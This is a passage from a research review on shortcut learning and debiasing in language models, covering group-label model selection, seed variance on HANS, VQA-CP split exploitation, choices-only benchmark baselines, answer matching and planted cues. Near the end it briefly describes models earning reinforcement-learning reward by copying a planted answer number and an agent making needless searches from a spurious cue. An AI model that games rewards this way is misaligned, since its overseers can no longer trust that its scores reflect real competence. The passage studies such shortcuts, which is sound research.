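Just Train Twice depends more heavily on knowing the cue. Liu and colleagues compared tuning it by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels, with tuning it by average accuracy, which does not. They did the same for Learning from Failure and for CVaR DRO, which minimises the loss on the training examples where it is currently highest. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on two image datasets. In Waterbirds the cue is the background. In CelebA the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair,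 and the cue is gender.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels (%) | Waterbirds, tuned without (%) | CelebA, tuned with group labels (%) | CelebA, tuned without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

When tuned without group labels, all three methods scored below standard training tuned with group labels, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Tuning by average accuracy typically favoured weaker regularisation and longer training.

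Average accuracy is a poor guide for choosing settings because small groups barely affect it. Neutral pairs with negation make up about 1% of MultiNLI. If a setting raises accuracy on them by 20 points and lowers it by 0.3 points everywhere else, average accuracy falls by about 0.1 points, so a researcher who chooses by average accuracy would reject the setting.

The labelled validation set can be small. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation examples, but only 76.0% with half as many.

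Careful tuning also improves standard training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method, ran each five times and selected by worst-group validation accuracy. On MultiNLI's worst group, standard training reached 67.6% and Just Train Twice 67.5%, so the lead of almost five points that Liu and colleagues had measured disappeared. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 85.5%, 13 points more than in Liu and colleagues' experiments and level with Just Train Twice. On CivilComments, Just Train Twice kept a lead of 6.5 points, but sampling toxic and non-toxic comments with equal probability did as well. Just Train Twice has two more settings than standard training, so 50 combinations cover its options less thoroughly, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

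The method may also get little useful signal from its first model's errors on MultiNLI. The worst group made up only 2.2% of those errors, compared with 1.0% of the whole training set. On Waterbirds, the shares were 19.1% and 1.2%.

Idrissi and colleagues then chose models by average validation accuracy instead. Across four datasets, mean worst-group accuracy fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for standard training and from 74.1% to 54.4% for Just Train Twice. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

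Another option that requires no group labels is *worst-class accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever label the model handles worst. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets in *Change is Hard* (2023) and found selection by this measure surprisingly effective. It may be less useful on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues' standard model got 67.9% of neutral pairs with negation right, but such pairs are rare. Assuming the same proportions as in training, its accuracy would be about 81% on all neutral pairs and about 80% on contradictions. Worst-class accuracy would then be the accuracy on contradictions, and would miss any improvement on neutral pairs with negation.

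*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method it compares, including methods designed to need no group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies Just Train Twice as a method that relies on group labels in the validation set, and tunes its own method on inferred groups.

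Inferred groups can mislead model selection, however. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, validation scores based on SpRAy's groups had no meaningful relation to test scores on one dataset, so selecting a model by them was about as good as picking one at random. Even with correct group labels, the relation was fragile because the validation sets contained few minority examples, which a bad model could classify correctly by chance. Methods with few settings to tune suffered less because they produced fewer candidate models.

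Jo and colleagues report that their reweighting method can do well on Waterbirds when they select models by average validation accuracy and the validation data represent the test distribution. Such a validation set needs no group labels, but collecting it requires knowing the test distribution in advance.

### One hundred training runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93% of its examples on average.

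On HANS, the same models differed widely. The table covers the non-entailed items, on which the heuristics fail.

| Heuristic | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

On pairs that swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. On passives, no model exceeded 4%.

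McCoy and colleagues think that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding that supports this. Models that did well on the lexical overlap items and models that failed them lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. An average over a few runs therefore partly reflects how many landed in each basin.

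The spread limits what a small number of runs can show. If a score has standard deviation $\sigma$ and each of two methods has $n$ runs, the difference between their means has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

If scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap items have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 12$ points across runs, and each method is run five times, the difference between two methods' mean scores has a standard error of 7.6 points. Two equally good methods would then differ by more than five points about half the time. A researcher would need about 90 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true five-point difference.

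Average HANS accuracy is more stable because those items make up only a sixth of the test. Its standard deviation works out to two to three points, depending on how closely the categories vary together. With five runs per method, chance can easily produce a gap of three or four points. The gains of six or seven points from product of experts exceed that, but differences of one or two points between debiasing methods fall below it.

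Baselines also vary between research groups. Averaged over all categories, the 100 models scored about 57% on HANS, while Clark and colleagues' standard BERT scored 62.4% over eight runs. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so details of the training setup probably affect scores about as much as some debiasing methods do. Comparing a new method with a baseline from another paper is therefore risky.

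Some gains are clearly large enough to distinguish from standard training. Mendelson and Belinkov measured a 26-point rise for joint product of experts on the non-entailed lexical overlap items, about three times its standard error, with five runs per method. Confidence regularisation reached 53%, which can't be reliably distinguished from standard training in these runs.

Clark and colleagues suspected that combining two models makes results on HANS even less stable. Mendelson and Belinkov found mixed evidence for this. Joint product of experts reduced the standard deviation on HANS items from 19 points to 5 for models trained on MNLI, but raised it from 6 to 11 for models trained on SNLI.

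### Exploiting the construction of VQA-CP

VQA-CP's builders grouped questions by their opening words and answer, then assigned each group at random to training or test. As a result, answers that are common in the training set tend to be rare in the test set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, by Teney and colleagues, shows that both trained models and a program that guesses at random can exploit this reversal.

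One of their methods takes an ordinary trained model and excludes its top answer, which raises accuracy on yes/no questions from 43% to 82%. Another pairs each question with a random image during training and penalises the model for giving the correct answer a high probability. The table gives overall accuracy on questions held out from the training set, on the VQA-CP test set, and on the original VQA data after retraining on that data.

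| Method | Held-out training questions (%) | VQA-CP test (%) | VQA, after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 64.7 | 38.8 | 59.9 |
| Favourite answer forbidden | 30.9 | 40.6 | 31.8 |
| Random images, weaker penalty | 59.3 | 51.2 | 59.2 |
| Random images, stronger penalty | 54.2 | 55.4 | 57.2 |

The stronger penalty gives a higher test score than learned-mixin with the entropy penalty, which scored 52.0%. But compared with the weaker penalty, it improves accuracy only on yes/no and number questions, and lowers it from 46.0% to 44.2% on other questions. Choosing the penalty by overall test accuracy therefore selects the model that exploits the split more.

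VQA-CP has no official validation set, and many researchers tuned their methods on its test set. This tuning can lead a method to exploit the reversal of answer frequencies between the training and test sets, even if nobody designed it to.

Researchers usually measured how much accuracy a method loses on ordinary data by retraining on the original VQA dataset, which hides most of the loss. The stronger penalty lowers accuracy by 10.5 points on held-out VQA-CP training questions but by only 2.7 points after retraining. The original dataset pairs each question with two images that call for different answers, so its answers are more evenly balanced and the method has less imbalance to reverse. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both ordinary and shifted data and concentrating on questions that do not ask for a number or a yes or no. They also want future benchmarks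 to cover several kinds and degrees of shift.

HANS is harder to exploit in this way because half of its items are entailments. But knowledge of the test still influenced the methods. One feature in Clark and colleagues' biased model for HANS is whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, which is one of the three heuristics HANS tests. Label-free methods don't use such features, but tuning them on the challenge set reintroduces some of that knowledge.

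### Probing a debiased model for the cue

Even a real gain on a challenge set shows only that a model's answers improved. Mendelson and Belinkov looked for the cue in BERT's internal vectors using a *probe*, in this case a linear classifier that detects full word overlap. Half of the pairs had full overlap, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how easily the probe finds the information. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the overlap labels to someone who already has the vectors. The procedure splits the data into blocks, trains the probe on the blocks sent so far, and uses its predictions to encode the next one. A correct label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probe that learns quickly gives a short code. *Compression* compares this with the cost of sending the labels without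 any predictions:

$$C = \frac{N\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $K$ the number of possible labels and $L_{\text{online}}$ the length of the code. For the 18,542 MNLI training pairs in this test, sending the labels without predictions takes one bit per pair. A compression of 3.2 reduces the total to about 5,800 bits, and a compression of 4.9 to about 3,800.

| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | HANS, non-entailed lexical overlap (%) |
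|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Standard training on MNLI | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 ± 18.8 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT trained first | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 ± 5.5 |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 ± 4.8 |
| Confidence regularisation, shallow model | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 ± 14.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.9 | 93.0 | 74.0 ± 5.8 |

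Standard training on MNLI already makes overlap easier to extract than it was after pretraining, and every debiasing method makes it easier still. Strengthening the debiasing by raising the exponent $\gamma$ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4 also increased compression. The effect seems specific to the cue, since the debiased models differed little from the standard one on nine general linguistic properties, such as verb tense.

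The evidence that more robust models encode the cue more strongly is weaker. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated robustness with compression, their measure of how strongly a model encodes the cue, across debiased models in seven combinations of cue and dataset. Six correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, but each rests on only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant on its own. There were also exceptions, such as confidence regularisation on SNLI, which raised accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items from 48% to 62% while compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2.

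A model may need to represent a cue to discount it. Under product of experts, it can use the cue to correct for the biased model's errors, as in Clark and colleagues' experiment with dependent digits. Debiased focal loss involves no such correction, but it gives a large weight to pairs with full word overlap and no entailment. To get these right without failing on ordinary entailments, a model has to pay close attention to word order when the words match, and noticing the match would help it do so. Nobody has shown that the debiased models work this way, and a probe can't determine whether they do, because a model may not use the information that a probe can extract.

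If someone reuses a debiased model by training a new classifier on its vectors, that classifier could learn the cue at least as easily as one trained on a standard model's vectors. Mendelson and Belinkov consider this a possible concern for social bias, though they tested only dataset cues.

### Switching to another cue

A model that stops relying on one cue could start relying on another that nobody has measured. This is hard to test on real datasets because nobody can list all their cues. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, therefore built six two-label tasks, each with exactly two planted cues that are independent of each other and of the correct rule. They debiased BERT against one, the *targeted* cue, and left the other *hidden* from the debiasing method.

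Three tasks use pairs of number sequences. The model has to decide which sequence starts with the larger number, which has the larger sum of its first five numbers, or whether either of these sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three use sentences, and the model has to recognise synonyms, apply "and" and "or", or work out what a pronoun refers to. In the number tasks, the targeted cue is an inserted 1 or 2, and the hidden cue is a number that appears at the same position in both sequences.

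The table compares standard training with product of experts. Reliance on a cue is the probability that the model's prediction agrees with the cue, so 0.5 means no reliance. The last two columns give accuracy on examples that contain neither cue.

| Task | Targeted cue, standard | Targeted cue, PoE | Hidden cue, standard | Hidden cue, PoE | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, PoE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
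| Larger first number | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Larger sum | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 83.0 | 80.8 |
| Divisibility | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| Synonyms | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| "And" and "or" | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Pronouns | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 50.2 | 50.6 |

Product of experts removed nearly all reliance on the targeted cue, so a challenge set for that cue would have made the method look successful. But reliance on the hidden cue rose in every task and became almost total in three of them. Accuracy without the cues barely improved in any task. Reweighting gave similar results, but shifted reliance to the hidden cue more strongly on the sum and "and"/"or" tasks.

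The loss helps explain why the main model switches from the targeted cue to the hidden one. Where the targeted cue is absent, the biased model gives both labels a probability of 0.5, so the main model trains with ordinary cross-entropy. Using the hidden cue still lowers the loss on those examples, and when the correct rule is hard to learn, the hidden cue is the easiest feature left. Before debiasing, the targeted cue had kept the model from learning the hidden one, an effect called gradient starvation.

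Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing consistently increases reliance on the hidden cue, but in their results confidence regularisation lowered that reliance in three of the six tasks. However, confidence regularisation usually left more reliance on the targeted cue than the other methods did.

They also removed the hidden cue from the data to see whether a model would learn the task once debiasing had countered the only shortcut. Product of experts raised accuracy on the first-number task from 86.7% to 95.2%. On the sum task, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 69.8%, and on divisibility and pronouns it stayed close to chance. Debiasing can therefore help a model use a rule it is able to learn, but it doesn't make a difficult rule learnable.

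The best method also depended on the data. In further experiments on the synonym task, models trained with product of experts or reweighting relied less on the targeted cue as the dataset grew. Deleting the examples that contained the cue worked worst when the cue was common, because few examples remained. When some labels were wrong, models trained normally or with confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted cue, while those trained with the other methods relied more on the hidden one.

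The main conclusions also held for DeBERTa-large, a stronger model, but we can't tell from these artificial tasks how often such switches happen in practice. A label-free method may also discourage several cues at once, missing only those that its biased model doesn't pick up. On MNLI, the evidence for switching is weak. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained against a hypothesis-only model, HANS accuracy fell by 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. Utama and colleagues debiased models without naming a cue, and these models did slightly better than ones with standard training on all four of the other inference datasets they tried.

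## Shortcuts in large language models and their benchmarks

Most of the debiasing results so far come from fine-tuned models like BERT. A current language model that is prompted instead may never have been trained on the benchmark's training set, but the benchmark still contains the cues, and the model may have learned similar patterns from other text. A benchmark can therefore be solvable from cues that strong models don't rely on. A model that doesn't rely on a benchmark's cues may still learn new ones during further training.

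### Answering without the question

Many benchmarks for language models are multiple-choice tests. Their partial-input baseline is the *choices-only prompt*, which lists the answer options but leaves out the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) used such prompts to test four open models on HellaSwag, ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects). The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly higher than for always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, picked the correct HellaSwag ending 58.5% of the time, 33 points above the accuracy of always choosing the most common letter.

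The models might have seen the test questions during pretraining. To check, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but replaced all four options with copies of the correct one, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could beat guessing. They also tried empty options and no options at all. Only one result was above the baseline, and only barely. However, the test would not detect a model that remembered the wording of the correct answer but not its letter, and such a model would still do well on the choices-only prompt.

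They then showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepts $k$ options including the correct one, it scores $1/k$, since it would have to guess among them. It scores 0 if it accepts only wrong options and 0.25 if it rejects all four. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than choices-only accuracy, so comparing options helped the models, for example by letting them notice one even number among three odd ones. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with one ending at a time. This is consistent with a difference in style between the correct endings, which people wrote, and the wrong ones, which a model wrote.

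Models can also infer the missing question from the options. When the models had to write the question and then answer it, they did about as well as with the choices-only prompt. In 43 ARC cases, Llama 2 wrote a question that one of the options answered, then chose the right answer. In 42% of these cases, its question meant the same as the original.

### Classifiers trained on the options alone

Prompting reveals only the cues that a model can already use. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on the benchmark's own training set if there was one. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test questions and tested it on the other half.

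| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Trained on options alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50 | 83 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 |

GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of HellaSwag. Models prompted with only the answer choices do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier did better on GoldenSwag. Removing questions with several plausible endings may make the remaining correct endings easier to recognise, with or without the context.

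MMMU-Pro's questions are about images, but the classifier was given neither the images nor the questions. Its 51% accuracy may be inflated, because the benchmark presents the same questions in two formats and Chandak and colleagues pooled both. If the random split put one copy of a question in the training half and the other in the test half, the classifier could have memorised the answer.

Answer options written by language models seem to add cues, as model-written hypotheses did in NLI. MMLU-Pro expands MMLU's four options to ten by adding wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Guessing correctly becomes much harder, but the classifier's accuracy rose slightly. The classifier reached 61% on a replication of MMLU in which a model wrote both the questions and the options.

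These scores measure what a classifier can learn from a benchmark, which may be more than a prompted model uses. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B got 23% right when prompted with only the answer choices and 41% after training. As with hypothesis-only baselines, a model that sees the whole question may not use the cues at all.

### Telling a cue from a good guess

A model shown only the answer options "Styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can" could choose the can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow cue. It could also choose the can after inferring that the question is probably about recycling. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases in *BenchMarker*. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answered from the options alone and then guessed the question. The tool reports a shortcut if the majority answer is correct but the guessed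 question doesn't match the real one. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched and agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of the questions correctly from the options alone, but the tool reported shortcuts in only 6%. The tool's shortcut rates were 12% on MMLU and 31% on HellaSwag. Balepur and colleagues conclude that choices-only accuracy overstates the problem.

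It does, but 6% is probably too low for TruthfulQA. A model could pick an answer by a surface cue and then think of a question that fits it, which is easy when the options are full sentences about one topic. Namjoo and colleagues showed that six surface features separate TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones fairly well. A model could also remember the question, since the tool found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online.

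The flagged questions had little effect on ordinary scores. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, ten models given the full questions scored 73% on questions with a reported shortcut and 77% on the others. Removing the flagged questions didn't change the models' ranking. If the models relied heavily on these cues, they should have done better on the flagged questions, unless those questions were harder in other ways.

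Badly written questions mattered more. The tool also checks questions against 19 rules from education research, such as having exactly one correct answer. Removing questions that broke two or more rules moved some models by two places in the ranking, with Gemini 2.5 Pro rising from third to first. Attempts to repair a benchmark can introduce such errors. The tool flagged 22% of MMLU-Pro questions as having a correct option marked wrong, compared with 10% in MMLU. One question is about how an atom's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", and one of the wrong answers added in MMLU-Pro is "does not change". Like the mislabelled examples that AFLite keeps, such questions lower scores without making the test more demanding.

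### Reasoning models as test-takers

Reasoning before answering may do little to help models exploit cues in the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without reasoning. When models saw the full question, reasoning raised accuracy in 27 of 36 cases according to the paper's introduction, or 25 according to its results section. When they saw only the options, it raised accuracy in 15 cases, and more reasoning made little difference. All the models still scored well above chance without the questions, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC right.

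Balepur and colleagues then read 180 reasoning traces from three models that were given only the answer choices of ARC questions. In some traces, the model relied on a shallow cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, eliminated false statements, noticed what the options had in common or guessed the missing question. Shallow cues were more common in ARC traces that led to wrong answers, but on MMLU no strategy clearly predicted whether the answer was right.

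When a trace guessed the question on ARC, the guess matched the original in 83% of successful cases and 9% of failures. This is consistent with models solving the test by reconstructing the question, though memorising the question would produce the same pattern. A trace may also leave out what determined the answer. The researchers tested for this by altering options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the correct one. In every case the model either mentioned the change or gave a different answer. This is reassuring about obvious cues but is weaker evidence about subtle ones.

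The same models' traces for full questions also contained shallow remarks, usually after the model had solved the problem. For instance, one trace for a question about a turtle's speed included the remark that some options were too fast to be plausible.

The clearest sign that models may use cues in the answer options even when they see the full question came from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored almost as well from the options alone as with the question, so cues could account for much of their ordinary score. With reasoning, they gained noticeably more from seeing the question.

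Reading a model's reasoning traces can also help repair a question. One ARC question asks which item could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the answer without seeing the question by picking the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it wrongly chose the bottle.

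### New inference items with and without cues

The most recent evidence on MNLI's cues comes from November 2026. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on sentence pairs from which they had removed certain kinds of words. If a model still gives the right answer without the nouns, something other than the full meaning must be helping it. They measure how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remains:

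$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c},$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on the intact pairs, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is accuracy after the removal, and $c$ is chance. A model that falls from 90% to 70% on a task with three labels keeps about 65%.

Removing words can also make a model give almost every pair the same label. When a model's answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score. On MNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% by raw accuracy and 49% after the correction.

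When nouns were removed from the text, the seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% on MNLI but only 14–29% on Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned first, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI, but it was tested on only 400 items per task. MNLI items whose premises appeared in the public pretraining data of OLMo, one of the model families, held up no better than the rest, which is evidence against memorisation as the reason models held up better on MNLI.

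To rule out memorisation, the researchers created new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either in the style of MNLI or with instructions to avoid its known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. The table gives the range across models.

| | MNLI style (168 pairs) | Without known cues (148 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact pairs (%) | 98–100 | 93–98 |
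| $R$ without nouns (%) | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| $R$ with only nouns and verbs (%) | 42–59 | 62–74 |

Removing nouns leaves words like "not" and "never" in place, and every model then did relatively better on the MNLI-style pairs. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes those words, and all seven models tested this way did relatively worse on the MNLI-style pairs. Large language models can therefore use the cues that Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018, even without fine-tuning on MNLI.

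The models seem to have very little need for the known cues when the pairs are intact. Each model scored between one and five points lower on the pairs without those cues, and on 148 pairs five points is about seven answers. The hypotheses without cues were also longer, which may explain some of the difference. The set is small, and most pairs had only one annotator, but accuracy of 93–98% is much better than BERT's on HANS. However, the new pairs don't specifically test word overlap.

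Fine-tuning on a small dataset can still leave a model with HANS-type errors. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI. Guiding the training with a general principle for the task improved HANS accuracy, mainly on the non-entailed items.

Other tests change a question's wording and check whether accuracy falls. In *Caliper* (2026), nine frontier models that had scored 90–96% on the original version of CRASS, a test of counterfactual reasoning, lost an average of 29.6 points when the researchers replaced familiar content words. The average loss on e-CARE, a test about causes and effects, was 18.0 points. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) found the same sensitivity, on a smaller scale, in 23 models. Changing words significantly lowered performance for nearly all of them, while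 changing sentence structure had much less effect. The models' rankings also shifted.

These drops show that models depend on particular words, but such dependence isn't always a shortcut. Knowledge about familiar nouns also helps people answer causal questions. Tests with planted cues or cue-free items give better evidence about shortcuts because the researcher knows what the cue is.

### Answer matching

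Removing the options prevents a model from comparing them. In *answer matching*, the model receives only the question and writes an answer. A second model then receives the question, this answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. Language models that judge answers usually receive no reference, so they have to work out the correct answer themselves.

Chandak and colleagues compared several grading methods with a reliable standard, using Scott's $\pi$, which corrects agreement for chance:

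$$\pi = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

Here $A_o$ is the fraction of answers on which two graders agree, and $A_e$ is the fraction on which they would agree by chance. If each grader marks half of the answers correct, $A_e$ is 0.5. Agreement on 98.5% of the answers then gives $\pi = 0.97$, and agreement on 63% gives $\pi = 0.26$.

They first used difficult problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark whose answers a program can check.

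| Way of grading the same problems | Scott's $\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85% of the disagreements, the model got credit on ordinary multiple choice for a problem it could not solve without the options. Cues explain only part of this, because a model can also guess, or notice that its result isn't among the options and try again, which is legitimate in an exam but doesn't help a user who has no options to offer.

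People graded answers to MMLU-Pro and the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, and recent models used for answer matching agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Without options, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond dropped by more than 20 points across models, and the best model scored 60%. The models' rankings also changed. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

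Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the multiple-choice questions because they were too vague without their options, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example with a deliberately vague answer. A question with several valid answers needs a reference for each. Answer matching removes cues in the options, but the question can still contain cues.

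### Planted cues in small language models

A model that does well on full questions may still learn to rely on a cue in new training data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about one billion parameters, on 2,000 examples from SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative film reviews. Singh planted a cue in a chosen share of the examples by putting negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Llama's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 93.2% with no planted cue to 49.0% when 99% of the training data had it, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

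Llama's 49% is about what a model would score by calling every review positive. A model that follows the cue would do this because SST-2's text is already in lower case. Only about 20 training examples lacked the cue, and roughly half of those were lower-case negative reviews, the only examples that contradict it.

The damage depended on the cue. At 99%, Gemma still got 84.2% of ordinary reviews right when the cue was a prefix naming one of two speakers. Singh also selected MNLI examples so that word overlap predicted the label. At 99%, Llama scored 95.8% on examples that fit the overlap rule and 81.1% on a balanced set.

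Singh's remedy uses two linear probes on the model's internal vectors, one for the task label and one for the cue. Each probe has a direction, $w_c$ for the label and $w_s$ for the cue, and their *entanglement* is

$$|\cos(w_c, w_s)| = \frac{|w_c^\top w_s|}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}.$$

A value of 0 means the cue can vary without affecting the label direction. A value of 1 means that making a text look more like it is written in capitals also makes it look more negative (or more positive). During training, a penalty with a weight of 0.1 discourages correlation between the examples' positions along the two directions. The method refits the probes every ten steps because the directions move as the model learns. It needs bias labels, since someone has to name the cue and mark which of the probe's examples contain it.

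The next table gives accuracy without the cue's help after training with the cue at 99%. These runs used 10,000 examples, which is probably why Llama's standard score for capitals is 69.6% rather than 49.0%.

| Cue | Model | Standard (%) | With penalty (%) | Just Train Twice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
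| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 | 81.6 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 | 81.6 |

The penalty helped with capitals and word overlap but not with the speaker prefix. Singh attributes this to the speaker direction already being almost at right angles to the label direction, which left nothing to separate. However, in the runs that tracked Llama's deeper layers during training, entanglement was roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for both the speaker prefix and word overlap, so entanglement may not predict well where the penalty will help. The gains are exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, an odd coincidence for separately trained models, so the result needs replication.

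Just Train Twice failed on capitals because Llama's first round of training left only seven errors among 10,000 examples.

Writing style can also be a cue, and it is harder to spot in a dataset than capitals. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway depending on the label. On an emotion dataset, BERT's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 18.7% when they reversed the relation between style and label. None of the three robust training methods they tested resisted every kind of planted cue.

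### Cues in prompts and in reinforcement learning

A model can pick up a cue without any change to its parameters through *in-context learning*, in which it infers a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* that models of the time used cues in such examples, and that larger models were more likely to do so. Larger models may be better at finding patterns in a prompt, including ones the user did not intend.

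Models can also learn shortcuts through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) numbered each mathematics problem with its own correct answer, so a model could earn the reward by copying the number. This setup produced examples of shortcut reasoning for a detector to find.

In agents, a shortcut may affect an action but not the final answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use web search and a Python interpreter. The training data were 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. In one run, every factual question began with a line naming a web index as the question's source. This line does not indicate whether a search is needed.

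After training, they added the same line to mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the line raised the search rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. On harder problems, it raised the rate from 2.7% to 22.6%. GSM8K accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it, because the agent could ignore the search results. Someone checking only the final answers would probably have missed the extra searches.

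Code-related cues, such as a Python notebook header, had no comparable effect when they appeared on the mathematics problems in training. Yang and colleagues argue that this is because an agent links a cue to a tool only after learning to use that tool well. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics barely improved. The meaning of the cue also mattered, since code-related cues on the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points.

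The argument about skill is plausible, but it rests on one task that the agent learned and one that it didn't, with a single run for each cue. The two tasks also used different tools, which could explain the difference.

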